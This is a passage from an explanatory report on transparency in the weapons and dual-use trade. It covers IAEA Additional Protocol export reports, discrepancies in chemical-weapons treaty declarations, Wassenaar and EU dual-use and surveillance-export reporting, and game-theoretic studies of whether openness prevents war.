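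The scheme called for reports of exports and imports of nuclear material, and of exports of listed equipment and other materials. States could also report their imports of equipment and their own production of nuclear material, according to Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (2023). Thirty-five states and the European Union eventually signed up, but Goodman and Stern, citing the agency's review of 2022, say few states had submitted reports. They think the binding system made the voluntary one redundant.

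The scheme's most lasting contribution was its list of equipment. The negotiators of the binding system adopted the list with little debate because they did not want to draw up a new one.

The binding system is the Additional Protocol, which a state signs on top of its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the model text in May 1997. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), the exporting state reports the identity and quantity of the listed items in each shipment, where in the receiving state they will be used, and when they left. The report is due within 60 days of the end of the quarter, a deadline similar to the one the failed arms convention of 1925 would have set. The importing state has to confirm the details only if the agency asks, and then has 60 days to reply. For a shipment in January, the exporting state's report would be due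 by the end of May, and the importing state's answer could follow by the end of July.

The list covers reactors and their main equipment, heavy water and graphite for reactors, and equipment for plants that enrich uranium, convert it, make fuel, produce heavy water, or reprocess used fuel to extract its plutonium. Most entries apply only to items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. A few have thresholds. For example, an exporter must report nuclear-grade graphite only after sending one country more than 30 tonnes in 12 months, and the exporting government decides whether the graphite is for a reactor.

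By 30 June 2025, 144 states had brought an Additional Protocol into force, while 47 others had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought one into force. States can choose whether to sign, and a couple of those still without a protocol in force have substantial nuclear industries. The five official nuclear-weapon states, which include some of the largest exporters, could also choose which of its measures to accept. For members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and others (1999) requires reports only on exports that leave the community.

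### From a report to an inspection

Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, stresses that the reports are meant to give the agency a fuller picture of each state's nuclear activities, not to control trade. Analysts therefore compare two countries' figures and also consider whether a country needs what it makes and buys. They can do so because states must also declare the scale of 15 activities, mostly the manufacture of sensitive parts.

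In *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)*, Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case involving two states, here called Ardonia and Belmark. Ardonia is expanding a declared enrichment plant. Last year it made about 10,000 centrifuge rotor tubes, assembled about 3,000 centrifuges and exported 1,000 tubes to Belmark.

If each centrifuge needs one tube, Ardonia used 3,000 of its 10,000 tubes and exported 1,000, leaving 6,000 unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse or in a secret plant. But some designs join several short tubes into one rotor. If each centrifuge needs three tubes, Ardonia used 9,000 and all 10,000 are accounted for. An analyst who doesn't know the design can't tell whether any tubes are missing.

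The export report is also a reason to check whether Belmark has a declared enrichment plant, assembles rotors, has bought other listed items, or has passed tubes on to someone else. A thousand tubes in a country with no centrifuge plant would need an explanation even if both governments' figures agreed. The UN Register doesn't allow this kind of check, because no government declares how many tanks its army needs.

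The agency can ask these questions even if Belmark has no protocol, because Ardonia's report alone reveals the sale. If Belmark does have one, the agency can write to it for clarification and then request access to the place where the tubes went. The agency normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors there can look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and read production and shipping records.

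States limited these powers when they negotiated the protocol. The agency may not verify the reports "mechanistically or systematically", and it must usually let the state explain an inconsistency before requesting access. A state that cannot let inspectors into an importer's premises must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way. These rules spare companies constant visits, but they also give a government time to prepare its explanation.

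### A list that has not changed since 1997

The states that drafted the protocol expected technology to change, so they let the Board amend the list without renegotiating the treaty. An amendment takes effect for every member after four months. The Board has never used this power. A committee considered it between 2005 and 2007 but could not agree on any recommendation.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept revising the control list on which the protocol's list was based. By 2019 it had added ten entries, including heat exchangers, neutron detectors and special valves for enrichment plants. It had also cut the threshold for zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, from 500 kg to 10 kg, and the threshold for nuclear-grade graphite from 30 tonnes to 1 kg. Because the protocol's list has not been updated to match, an exporter may need a licence for a shipment that it has no duty to report.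 The licensing office has already collected the details, so refusing to update the protocol's list saves governments little work.

The list of exports that states must report still omits flow-forming machines, which can make centrifuge rotor tubes. A state must declare that it manufactures the tubes, but a government that wants to hide a rotor factory is unlikely to do so, and the supplier need not report selling it the machine. The list also omits technology and software, so a company can send centrifuge drawings abroad without anyone having to report it. The 2023 panel that Sevini and colleagues summarised also found that states underreport parts of larger plants and single components sent to laboratories, apparently because officials do not think these exports need reporting.

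Goodman and Stern suggest updating the voluntary scheme's list first, which the Board can do separately. Governments that wanted to report the newer items could then start without waiting for other governments. This might work as it did in the 1990s. However, the few reports filed under the scheme suggest it would mainly attract states whose exports cause little concern.

The IAEA Bulletin's *Unfair Trade* (2009) records that the same committee also failed to adopt a proposal for governments to tell the agency about suspicious purchasing enquiries and the exports they had refused. The agency would have learned of attempted purchases that raised concerns, as refused exports often do. Reports of completed exports leave these attempts out because they come from suppliers that saw nothing wrong with the sale.

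### The three schedules of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and some of the ingredients used in the final step of making them, all of which have little or no civilian use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that are important for making weapons but that industry also uses in modest amounts. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including triethanolamine, which is common in cosmetics and cement but can also be used to make a blister agent.

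| | Reporting | Trade with states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Both states give notice 30 days before a transfer, and report it again after the end of the year | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Yearly national totals, by partner country | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Yearly national totals, by partner country | Exporter needs an end-use certificate |

The notice period for Schedule 1 chemicals is as long as the one Congress usually gets before an arms sale, but its function is to let the OPCW's staff check beforehand that both governments have described the same transfer. The staff can't veto it. The convention already restricts these transfers to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on. Checking in advance is practical because such shipments are rare and often tiny.

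Applying the same procedure to triethanolamine would overwhelm governments. For chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, each state instead adds up its companies' trade for the calendar year and sends the OPCW one figure per chemical and partner country, within 90 days of the year's end. These totals don't include the names of the companies, ships or end users.

### How honest totals come apart

Suppose that Ardonia and Belmark trade triethanolamine in 2025 and that nobody lies. The OPCW compares their totals:

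| | Ardonia's exports to Belmark | Belmark's imports from Ardonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chemical, sent and received in 2025 | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Sent in December, received in January | 20 tonnes | 0 |
| Contained in a weak mixture | 0 | 15 tonnes |
| Unloaded in Belmark on its way to Corvia | 40 tonnes | 0 |
| Total | 110 tonnes | 65 tonnes |

Ardonia leaves out the mixture because the OPCW's guidelines exempt Schedule 3 chemicals at concentrations of 30 per cent or less. Belmark counts it because its national law is stricter. Ardonia's customs forms list Belmark as the destination of the last shipment, whereas Belmark correctly treats it as goods in transit. The totals differ by 45 tonnes, though no chemicals are missing.

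Errors can also cancel out. If Belmark had ignored the mixture, the gap would have been 60 tonnes, so one difference in the rules hides part of the discrepancy caused by another, and could also hide a real theft.

The OPCW counts a discrepancy when the exporter's and importer's declared totals differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. It also counts one when the exporter declares more than the threshold and the importer declares nothing. For example, if a hypothetical exporter, Ardonia, records 31 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer, Belmark, weighs the same cargo at 29, only Ardonia must declare it, so a two-tonne difference becomes a discrepancy. If Belmark enters "less than 30" instead of leaving the line out, the OPCW can see that it did import some. But if 25 tonnes went missing between two declared totals, the difference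 would be too small to count as a discrepancy and prompt a letter.

Simple mistakes also create discrepancies between declarations. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes an exporter that declares 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine against the importer's 20. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of those tonnes were really triethanolamine, the next chemical on the list. It had also sold 11 tonnes of triethanolamine, too little to declare. After the correction, the exporter has 35 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine against the importer's 20, and 31 tonnes of triethanolamine against the importer's 32. Both differences are within the tolerance.

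Some gaps result from national rules, so correcting clerical errors would not close them. The UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* tells firms not to declare trade with Crown Dependencies such as Jersey. If a foreign cargo reaches London through Jersey, the exporting state may record it as an export to Britain while no British firm declares the import.

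### Seven in ten do not match

For 2019, states declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another. Of these, 817 were above the thresholds, and 581 of those (71 per cent) showed discrepancies, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), which took the figures from the OPCW. The discrepancies involved 92 states, and the rates for the preceding years were similar.

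In Wezeman's comparison of UN Register reports, 75 per cent of the entries he could check did not match. His method and the one used for chemical declarations differ too much for a close comparison. Still, a legal duty to declare, a permanent staff and a short list of named chemicals have not produced a record of chemical transfers that two governments can usually agree on.

Member states tried to fix this in December 2008 with guidelines on how to declare imports and exports. The OPCW (2017) reviewed the discrepancies for 2015 and found that the most common cause was that governments applied such decisions differently. OPCW staff write to both governments about each discrepancy and ask them to recheck their records. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) added an annex on resolving discrepancies, and a 2022 revision expanded the advice. In 2017 the international customs code gained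 separate headings for the most traded scheduled chemicals, so customs officers no longer had to pick them out of broader groups.

None of these measures had clearly lowered the rate of discrepancies by 2019. The letters can correct a particular entry, but the same firms and officials will probably repeat the mistake the next year if the national rules stay the same. Common rules for mixtures and shipment dates would remove more discrepancies than better forms would, but some legislatures would have to change their laws to fix a bookkeeping problem.

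### Whether trade reports have exposed a weapons programme

None of the best-known secret programmes first came to light through a routine transfer report. The clearest missed opportunity was Iran's import of about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991, which Iran did not report at the time and acknowledged in 2003. Transit matching is meant to catch such unreported imports. China did not promise to report such exports until 1991, and either it sent no report of this sale or the report produced no result for twelve years.

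Libya's nuclear programme shows why smugglers have little to fear from export reports. In October 2003, acting on intelligence, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and they had passed through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had an Additional Protocol at the time, so neither had to report the shipment. A protocol might not have helped, since a government can't report a nuclear-related export that its officials don't recognise as one. The factory's owners maintained they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

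South Korea's case is better evidence that the protocol works, though not that its trade reports do. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, the government told the agency that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Officials had looked into their own laboratories because the protocol required them to declare research.

Goodman and Stern make stronger claims for the trade data. They write that cross-checks have revealed anomalies and prompted investigations, and that export records have sometimes helped the agency date the start or end of an activity. They say some of these dates contradicted what the agency had heard from other sources. Goodman worked at the US State Department and Stern at a US government laboratory, so they were in a good position to know and had some interest in the system's success. They do not name any countries, and the agency's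 confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking their claims.

### What inspectors add

Inspectors can check whether an item is still where the exporter said it would be, which a published list can't show. Some proposals for verifying the ownership of AI chips would also require such checks. Inspectors can also find evidence of undeclared activity. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Its paperwork was consistent, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times.

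This advantage depends on access. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) says that the agency could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium because Iran would not cooperate. The agency did not know where all of that uranium was.

Chemical inspections are less closely tied to the trade figures. India's national authority, NACWC (2024), lists 383 OPCW inspections of Indian plants up to June 2024. The inspectors checked the plants' yearly declarations and confirmed that there were no Schedule 1 chemicals. A plant must declare itself if it makes, processes or consumes more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives amounts from 1 kg to 1 tonne, a tenth of the level above which a plant can be inspected.

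For Schedule 3, only plants that make the chemical must declare themselves. A factory that imports 500 tonnes and uses it all is not on the inspectors' list. Its purchases appear only as part of the national total, even though a government that wanted chemical weapons might well start by buying the ingredients abroad. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first quarter-century.

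### What secrecy costs

The IAEA's general safeguards rules of the 1960s, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbid the agency to publish what it learns or to pass it to "any State, organization or person". Its Board and the staff who need the information may see it. The Board can release summary lists of safeguarded items, and can release more if every state directly concerned agrees. The Additional Protocol also requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information that it learns through the protocol.

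Secrecy makes detailed reporting possible. Few exporters would publish the address of a customer's enrichment plant, and a public list of who supplies which centrifuge part would help anyone trying to build a smuggling network like A. Q. Khan's. States may also answer an awkward question more honestly if their rivals can't read the reply.

But secrecy also keeps the data from other exporters. If Corvia sells Belmark 1,000 rotor tubes, the agency can't warn Ardonia, whose licensing office is considering Belmark's order for 1,000 more. Each supplier knows only about its own modest sale, and only the agency can add the two together. It may not learn of the second sale until the tubes have arrived.

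Journalists and researchers can't help check the declarations either. The OPCW publishes the number of discrepancies without naming the trading partners, so outsiders can't tell whether the 581 discrepancies mostly involved harmless shipments of cosmetics ingredients or included a few that deserved an inspection.

Public trade statistics can reveal chemical exports that states do not have to declare to the OPCW. In 2018 the Belgian magazine *Knack* and Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war in Syria, found Belgian exports of isopropanol to Syria in the UN's trade data. Isopropanol is a common solvent and also an ingredient of sarin, but it is on none of the three schedules, so Belgium did not have to declare it. Belgian customs had already opened a case before the exports were found in the UN data, and in 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three companies of exporting the chemicals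 without the required licences. No one showed that the alcohol had reached a weapons plant, but the findings allowed the public to ask why the shipments had gone through for two years.

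## Reports on dual-use exports in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union

The IAEA can't tell one supplier what another has sold to the same customer. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 exporting states, share this information directly with one another but not with the public. The European Union collects similar information from its members and publishes much of it. Every EU country except Cyprus also belongs to Wassenaar, so largely the same licensing offices supply the information for both.

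### What Wassenaar members tell one another

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Western committee that had kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. It began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. The members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, but each government decides for itself whether to approve an export.

The dual-use list has two inner tiers, the Sensitive List and, within it, the Very Sensitive List. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out what members report for each:

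| Notice | Items | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms delivered | Eight categories of weapon | Every six months | Quantity, recipient state and, except for missiles, the model |
| Licences refused | Whole dual-use list | Twice a year, as totals | Destination, item, quantity, reason |
| Licences refused | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Case by case, within 60 days | Name and address of the buyer and any middlemen, stated use, reason |
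| Licences granted or transfers made | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Twice a year, as totals | Destination, item, quantity |

Reports of refusals matter most because a buyer refused in one country will often try another. Suppose Ardonia refuses to sell a Belmark company a laser on the Sensitive List. Within 60 days, every other member should know the company's name and the reason for the refusal. If the laser is on the ordinary list, the other members learn only that Ardonia refused some lasers for Belmark in the past half-year, so a licensing officer elsewhere would not recognise the company when it applied.

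Corvia may still approve the sale that Ardonia refused. For items on the two inner lists, if another member has refused an essentially identical transaction in the past three years, Corvia must tell all the members within 60 days of approving the sale. The laser may already be in Belmark by then, but the rule lets Ardonia complain that Corvia undercut it, which might make Corvia more careful next time.

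The arms notices cover more equipment than the UN Register does. They include warships from 150 tonnes, compared with 500 in the Register, as well as unarmed military drones and reconnaissance aircraft. Member states added small arms in 2003, "after years of debate" according to the Arms Control Association, a US research group.

All these notices concern exports to countries outside the group. A member need not report arms it delivers to Ukraine or dual-use goods it refuses to sell to Russia, because both countries belong to Wassenaar. The exchange is also voluntary, although members have agreed to take part.

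In January 1998 the US Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ordered companies to report twice a year on certain Sensitive List items that they had shipped to non-members under exceptions to the licence requirement. These shipments had no licensing files, so the government could report them only if the companies supplied the information.

Wassenaar's rules treat everything members exchange, and their discussions of it, as "privileged diplomatic communications". The rules give no reason, but there are plausible ones for keeping refusal notices secret. A notice names a company that may have done nothing wrong. If the company did intend to pass the goods on, publication would let it work out which part of its story the government had not believed. These reasons are much weaker for the half-yearly totals, which name no companies, and weaker still for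 arms deliveries, many of which the same governments publish through the UN Register.

Because the exchange is secret, outsiders also cannot judge how well it works. They cannot count the refusals or find out how often one member approved an export that another had refused.

### Sharing secrets with Russia

Wassenaar members take every decision by consensus, so Russia has kept its veto since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has used the veto to block several additions to the control lists. Russia may also be blocking new members. According to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Russia is holding up Montenegro's application although the country meets the conditions.

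The group still functions. Its members met in Vienna in December 2025 and updated the lists, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI calls such updates incremental. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to the trade-law publication WorldECR (2024), but Russia was still a member in late 2025.

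Other members have adopted the blocked controls on their own. In May 2024 EU ministers backed work on a law to do this, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits to the EU's control list (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025).

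This restores the controls but not the exchange of information, because Wassenaar's notices cover only items on Wassenaar's lists. If an EU country refuses to export an item that only the EU list covers, the rules don't require it to tell Japan or South Korea, which might receive the next application. The IAEA's outdated list of reportable exports leaves a similar gap.

The war also complicates reporting on items that are on the lists. Suppose Ardonia refuses to sell sensors to a trading company in Belmark because it suspects the company is buying for the Russian army. Ardonia is supposed to send the company's name and the reason for the refusal to every member, including Russia. Russian buyers would learn which of their suppliers had come under suspicion. Ardonia could quietly leave the case out or describe it vaguely. Outsiders cannot tell whether members have started doing this, because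 of the same confidentiality rule.

### The EU's report on arms exports

EU governments have published a joint report on arms exports for every year since 1998. The latest, the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026), covers 2024. It breaks down licences by value, destination and type of equipment, and gives the number of refusals for each destination and category. In October 2020 the EU's diplomatic service opened a public database, which now goes back to 2013. Readers can use it to find, for instance, what each member state licensed for export to Egypt in a particular year.

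All 27 members supply figures on licences, but only some supply figures on actual exports, so comparing the two totals can mislead. If two hypothetical members, Ardonia and Corvia, each license €100 million of arms and deliver €80 million, but only Ardonia reports deliveries, the joint table shows €200 million licensed and €80 million exported. Exporters would appear to have used 40 per cent of the licensed value, when they actually used 80 per cent. In an April 2025 review of the rules, the members committed to reporting the value of actual exports "where available", according to WorldECR (2025). A government without a system for collecting the figures can therefore continue to omit them.

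The EU handles refusals more strictly than Wassenaar does. When one member has refused a sale, any other member considering an essentially identical sale must consult it while the application is still open. The public report gives the number of consultations for each country and destination but does not identify the buyers. Euronews (2026) suggests publishing detailed data on end users and refused licences, and describes monitoring of weapons after delivery as weak.

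The number of refusals is not a reliable measure of how strict a government is. The Council of the European Union warns that arms companies usually don't apply for a licence when they expect a refusal. A country known to refuse all sales to Belmark may therefore have no refusals to report.

The report now takes longer to appear. The Council of the European Union published the figures for 2022 in December 2023, according to European Sources Online, but it did not adopt the report on 2024 until 21 April 2026. It published that report in the Official Journal on 15 June 2026, nearly 18 months after the end of 2024. EU governments had to submit their Arms Trade Treaty reports on 2024 by 31 May 2025, so the time ministries need to gather data can't explain most of the delay.

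### What the dual-use figures add up to

The EU covers dual-use goods in a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Article 26 requires the Commission to publish a yearly report on licences, refusals and enforcement, with more detail on surveillance technology. The first such report, the European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), came out in January 2025 with licence data for 2022.

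The latest edition, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), appeared on 25 June 2026. It puts the dual-use trade that members authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion, up from €71 billion in 2023:

| Licence | Number | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 18,549 | €24 billion | One exporter and one buyer |
| Global | 1,078 | €36.5 billion | One exporter, often several items and countries |
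| EU general | 89,388 uses | €9 billion | Exporters that meet set conditions, mostly for ten friendly countries |
| National general | 23,406 uses | €1 billion | Similar, under national rules |
| Other | 1,049 | €7 billion | Mainly transfers within the EU and national controls |

The global licences are the hardest to interpret. The Netherlands issued 186 of them, worth €32.8 billion. That is 90 per cent of the value of all global licences and more than two-fifths of the EU's authorised dual-use trade. Chip-making machines, the best-known Dutch dual-use export, may account for much of this value. Readers can't check this, because the European Commission publishes the number of global licences by item and destination but not their value.

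China ranks first among customers with 25 per cent of the value and the United States second with 21 per cent, but the ranking is distorted because it leaves out global licences, which are nearly half the total. The Commission acknowledges that the ranking understates Taiwan, Brazil, Singapore and Israel as customers.

The total also omits licences with no stated value. Belgium, Croatia, France, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden issued 379 global licences between them and gave no value for any. Denmark entered a value of zero for another 22. The national figures add up to €36.5 billion only if all these licences are counted as zero. Some governments may be unable to give a better figure, because global licences are often open-ended. Some individual licences also have placeholder values. Italy reported 11 licences for nuclear technology with a combined value of €11, presumably because someone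 entered one euro for each.

EU member states refused 487 applications, worth about €0.2 billion, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of authorised dual-use trade. The Commission gives a lower figure, 0.01 per cent, because it compares the refusals with the EU's total exports of goods, most of which never needed a licence. Both shares are small, and the warning about companies that don't apply also holds here.

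Reported violations of the rules rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. These totals don't show whether more companies broke the rules or officials noticed more violations.

### Surveillance technology and the problem of small numbers

When the EU adopted the regulation in 2021, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2021) called its duty to report on surveillance exports a landmark. The group expected the Commission to publish the number of licence applications for each type of technology and each member state, along with the destinations.

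In 2024, members received 320 applications for exports to 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers. Members issued 293 licences and refused 13. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20.

The Commission lists the technologies in one table and the destinations in another. Readers can therefore see that exporters applied 18 times to sell intrusion software, but not which of the 71 destinations those applications were for. Suppose that EU members receive two applications in a year, one for intrusion software and one for an interception system, and approve both. One product goes to Belmark, where the police jail journalists, and the other to Corvia, where judges supervise wiretaps. The two tables would be the same whichever country received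 the intrusion software.

This format comes from guidelines that the Commission agreed with the member states and published in January 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that the guidelines undermined the regulation, because outsiders can no longer judge whether it protects human rights. The Commission says that they improve public reporting while protecting commercial secrets, defence and foreign policy. A spokesperson said that the Commission "attaches great importance" to surveillance exports, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*.

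Transparency and commercial confidentiality conflict more when few companies export a product. Italy can publish a detailed table of its thousand or so individual dual-use licences without exposing anyone. But if a country has only one spyware company, a row showing one licence for intrusion software to a particular destination reveals who that company's customer is. Governments can therefore most plausibly claim trade secrecy for the exports that most concern the public. Human Rights Watch argues that the regulation's wording doesn't support such broad exemptions. It wants the Commission to publish the exporter, end user, destination, value and decision for each application.

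A compromise might be to list each technology with its destination but leave out the exporter and the country that issued the licence. Since most EU states have companies in this field, an entry for "intrusion software, Belmark, approved" would usually fit several possible sellers. It would still embarrass Belmark's government, and some member states would probably object to that as well.

### What outsiders have found

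Human Rights Watch got its main findings from freedom of information requests rather than the published tables. Between November 2024 and February 2026, it asked all 27 governments and the Commission for the data that members had submitted for the Article 26 report. Some governments refused and others answered in part. The exports disclosed included intrusion software, interception systems or both from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan in 2022. Polish records showed that one or more companies had sent interception technology to Rwanda in 2023, as Quartz (2026) also reported.

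Gallagher (2026) reported the findings in a Bloomberg article, *Europe Exports Spyware to Human Rights Abusers, Watchdog Says*, counting at least six EU countries that had sold such tools to states with poor records on political freedom. Article 26 had helped indirectly by making governments compile the records, which gave campaigners something specific to request even though the Commission published only totals.

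In June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) described a further set of Bulgarian documents, covering licences from 2018 to 2023 for technology made by the company Circles. The destinations included Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Brazil. Circles did not respond to the group's letters. The documents show that Bulgarian officials approved sales to governments whose human rights records were well known. They don't show what was delivered, or that anyone used the technology against a particular journalist or activist. Human Rights Watch says only that European surveillance exports have "likely contributed to abuses".

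Even detailed figures would have been published too late to stop these sales. Each Bulgarian licence was valid for one year, so one issued in 2022 would have expired by the end of 2023. The Commission's first report with figures for 2022 came out more than a year after that.

Earlier scandals came to light in other ways. In 2012 and 2013 security researchers traced European spyware to governments including those of Egypt, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of the French company Amesys for complicity in torture over sales to Libya and Egypt, which they deny. The Article 26 reports can't have helped in that case, because the first one came out more than three years later.

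Members of the European Parliament used scandals like these to press for the reporting rule. In a 2018 debate, Bernd Lange, a German member, complained that hardly anyone knew which exports governments approved, and that the facts emerged only through parliamentary questions or leaks. Members still question the EU's diplomatic service about arms exports, and it answered some of their questions in 2024. Cases in which the published figures led a government to withdraw a licence are harder to find.

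The Commission has begun evaluating the regulation, with surveys and a public consultation, according to PwC Deutschland's *EU Commission* (2026). It could use the evaluation to reconsider how often it publishes. Lange had asked for mandatory publication every three months. On that schedule, journalists could have asked about many of the one-year Bulgarian licences while the companies were still allowed to ship.

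## Studies of whether reporting reduces tension, harmful sales or diversion

Lange's quarterly reports would be worth the extra work only if published figures change what governments do. The history of a single register can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Political scientists have compared many countries over several decades, but mostly to study why states arm and whether exporters avoid repressive governments. Very little of this work is about registers.

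### How secrecy about strength can cause war

The argument that openness prevents war starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War is costly, so two governments that expect the same outcome should both prefer a settlement close to that outcome over fighting.

Suppose that Belmark and Corvia both claim a province worth 100, and that a war would do 10 worth of damage to each of them. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10), so any split that gives each side at least 40 is no worse than fighting. But suppose the odds are even only because Belmark has secretly imported armoured vehicles, and Corvia puts its own chances at 80 per cent. Corvia expects 70 from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves Belmark at most 30. Belmark expects 40 from fighting, so the two go to war. A register entry for the vehicles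 might have corrected Corvia's estimate.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites work by Branislav Slantchev and David Lindsey showing why a state may hide its strength even at the risk of war. If Belmark tells Corvia about the vehicles, Corvia can buy anti-tank missiles. A voluntary register is therefore least likely to receive the reports that would matter most, at least from the buyer.

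A state that arms in secret may also be attacked before it finishes. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state attacks to stop a rival from arming only when it can't see whether the rival has started, because if it could, the threat of certain punishment would deter the rival. Coe and Vaynman, who build on this work, ask why rivals don't allow inspections, which cost very little compared with an arms race.

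### When openness helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections close enough to prove Belmark isn't arming may also show Corvia where Belmark keeps its tanks and how many of them work. An agreement to limit arms has to make cheating risky for Belmark without making an attack too attractive to Corvia. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

A simplified version of their model shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose that a limit on Belmark's army would save the two countries 50 between them, which they can divide as they like. If Belmark cheats, it gains 50 when Corvia misses it and nothing when Corvia catches it. Corvia could also break the agreement, by using what its inspectors have learned to attack. Without inspections an attack would gain it 10, and the gain rises as the inspectors see more:

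| Chance of catching Belmark | Belmark's expected gain from cheating | Corvia's gain from attacking, after intrusive inspections | Corvia's gain from attacking, after discreet inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 80% | 10 | 50 | 30 |

Each country keeps the agreement only if its share of the 50 is at least as large as its gain from breaking it. With intrusive inspections, the two gains add up to 60 in every row, so no division of the 50 can satisfy both countries. Better detection doesn't help, because it raises Corvia's gain from breaking the agreement by as much as it lowers Belmark's. With discreet inspections and a 60 per cent chance of detection, the gains add up to 45, and both countries would keep the agreement if Belmark got 22 and Corvia 28. If inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a one-in-five chance of catching Belmark would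 be enough.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. Captured recordings show him and his officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. The recordings are good evidence because the men were not speaking for an audience. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

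Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see such large ships under construction. They reached no agreement on limiting armies or aircraft, because those limits would have needed inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some British stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

The third case includes the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same right. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. This resembles the discreet inspections in the table. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also become Soviet leader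 by the second round of talks, so the case can't show how much the sensor contributed. Vaynman argues in a later book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), that domestic political change can itself make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

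### Whether transfers raise the same problem

Corvia would learn much less from a register entry than from an inspection. The entry shows that Belmark received 40 vehicles last year, but not where they are, whether they run or who can drive them. Large weapons are also hard to hide, as battleships were in the 1920s, and the supplier already knows about the sale. The trade-off is therefore much milder for most transfers than for deployed forces, and defence ministries deserve some scepticism when they say that publishing last year's tank imports would help an enemy.

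The argument for secrecy is stronger for a country that imports nearly all its arms, as the importing states pointed out in 1925. It is stronger still for ammunition in wartime. If Belmark reported importing 96 air-defence missiles and Corvia knows it has fired 60 of them, Corvia can work out that 36 are left and time an attack accordingly.

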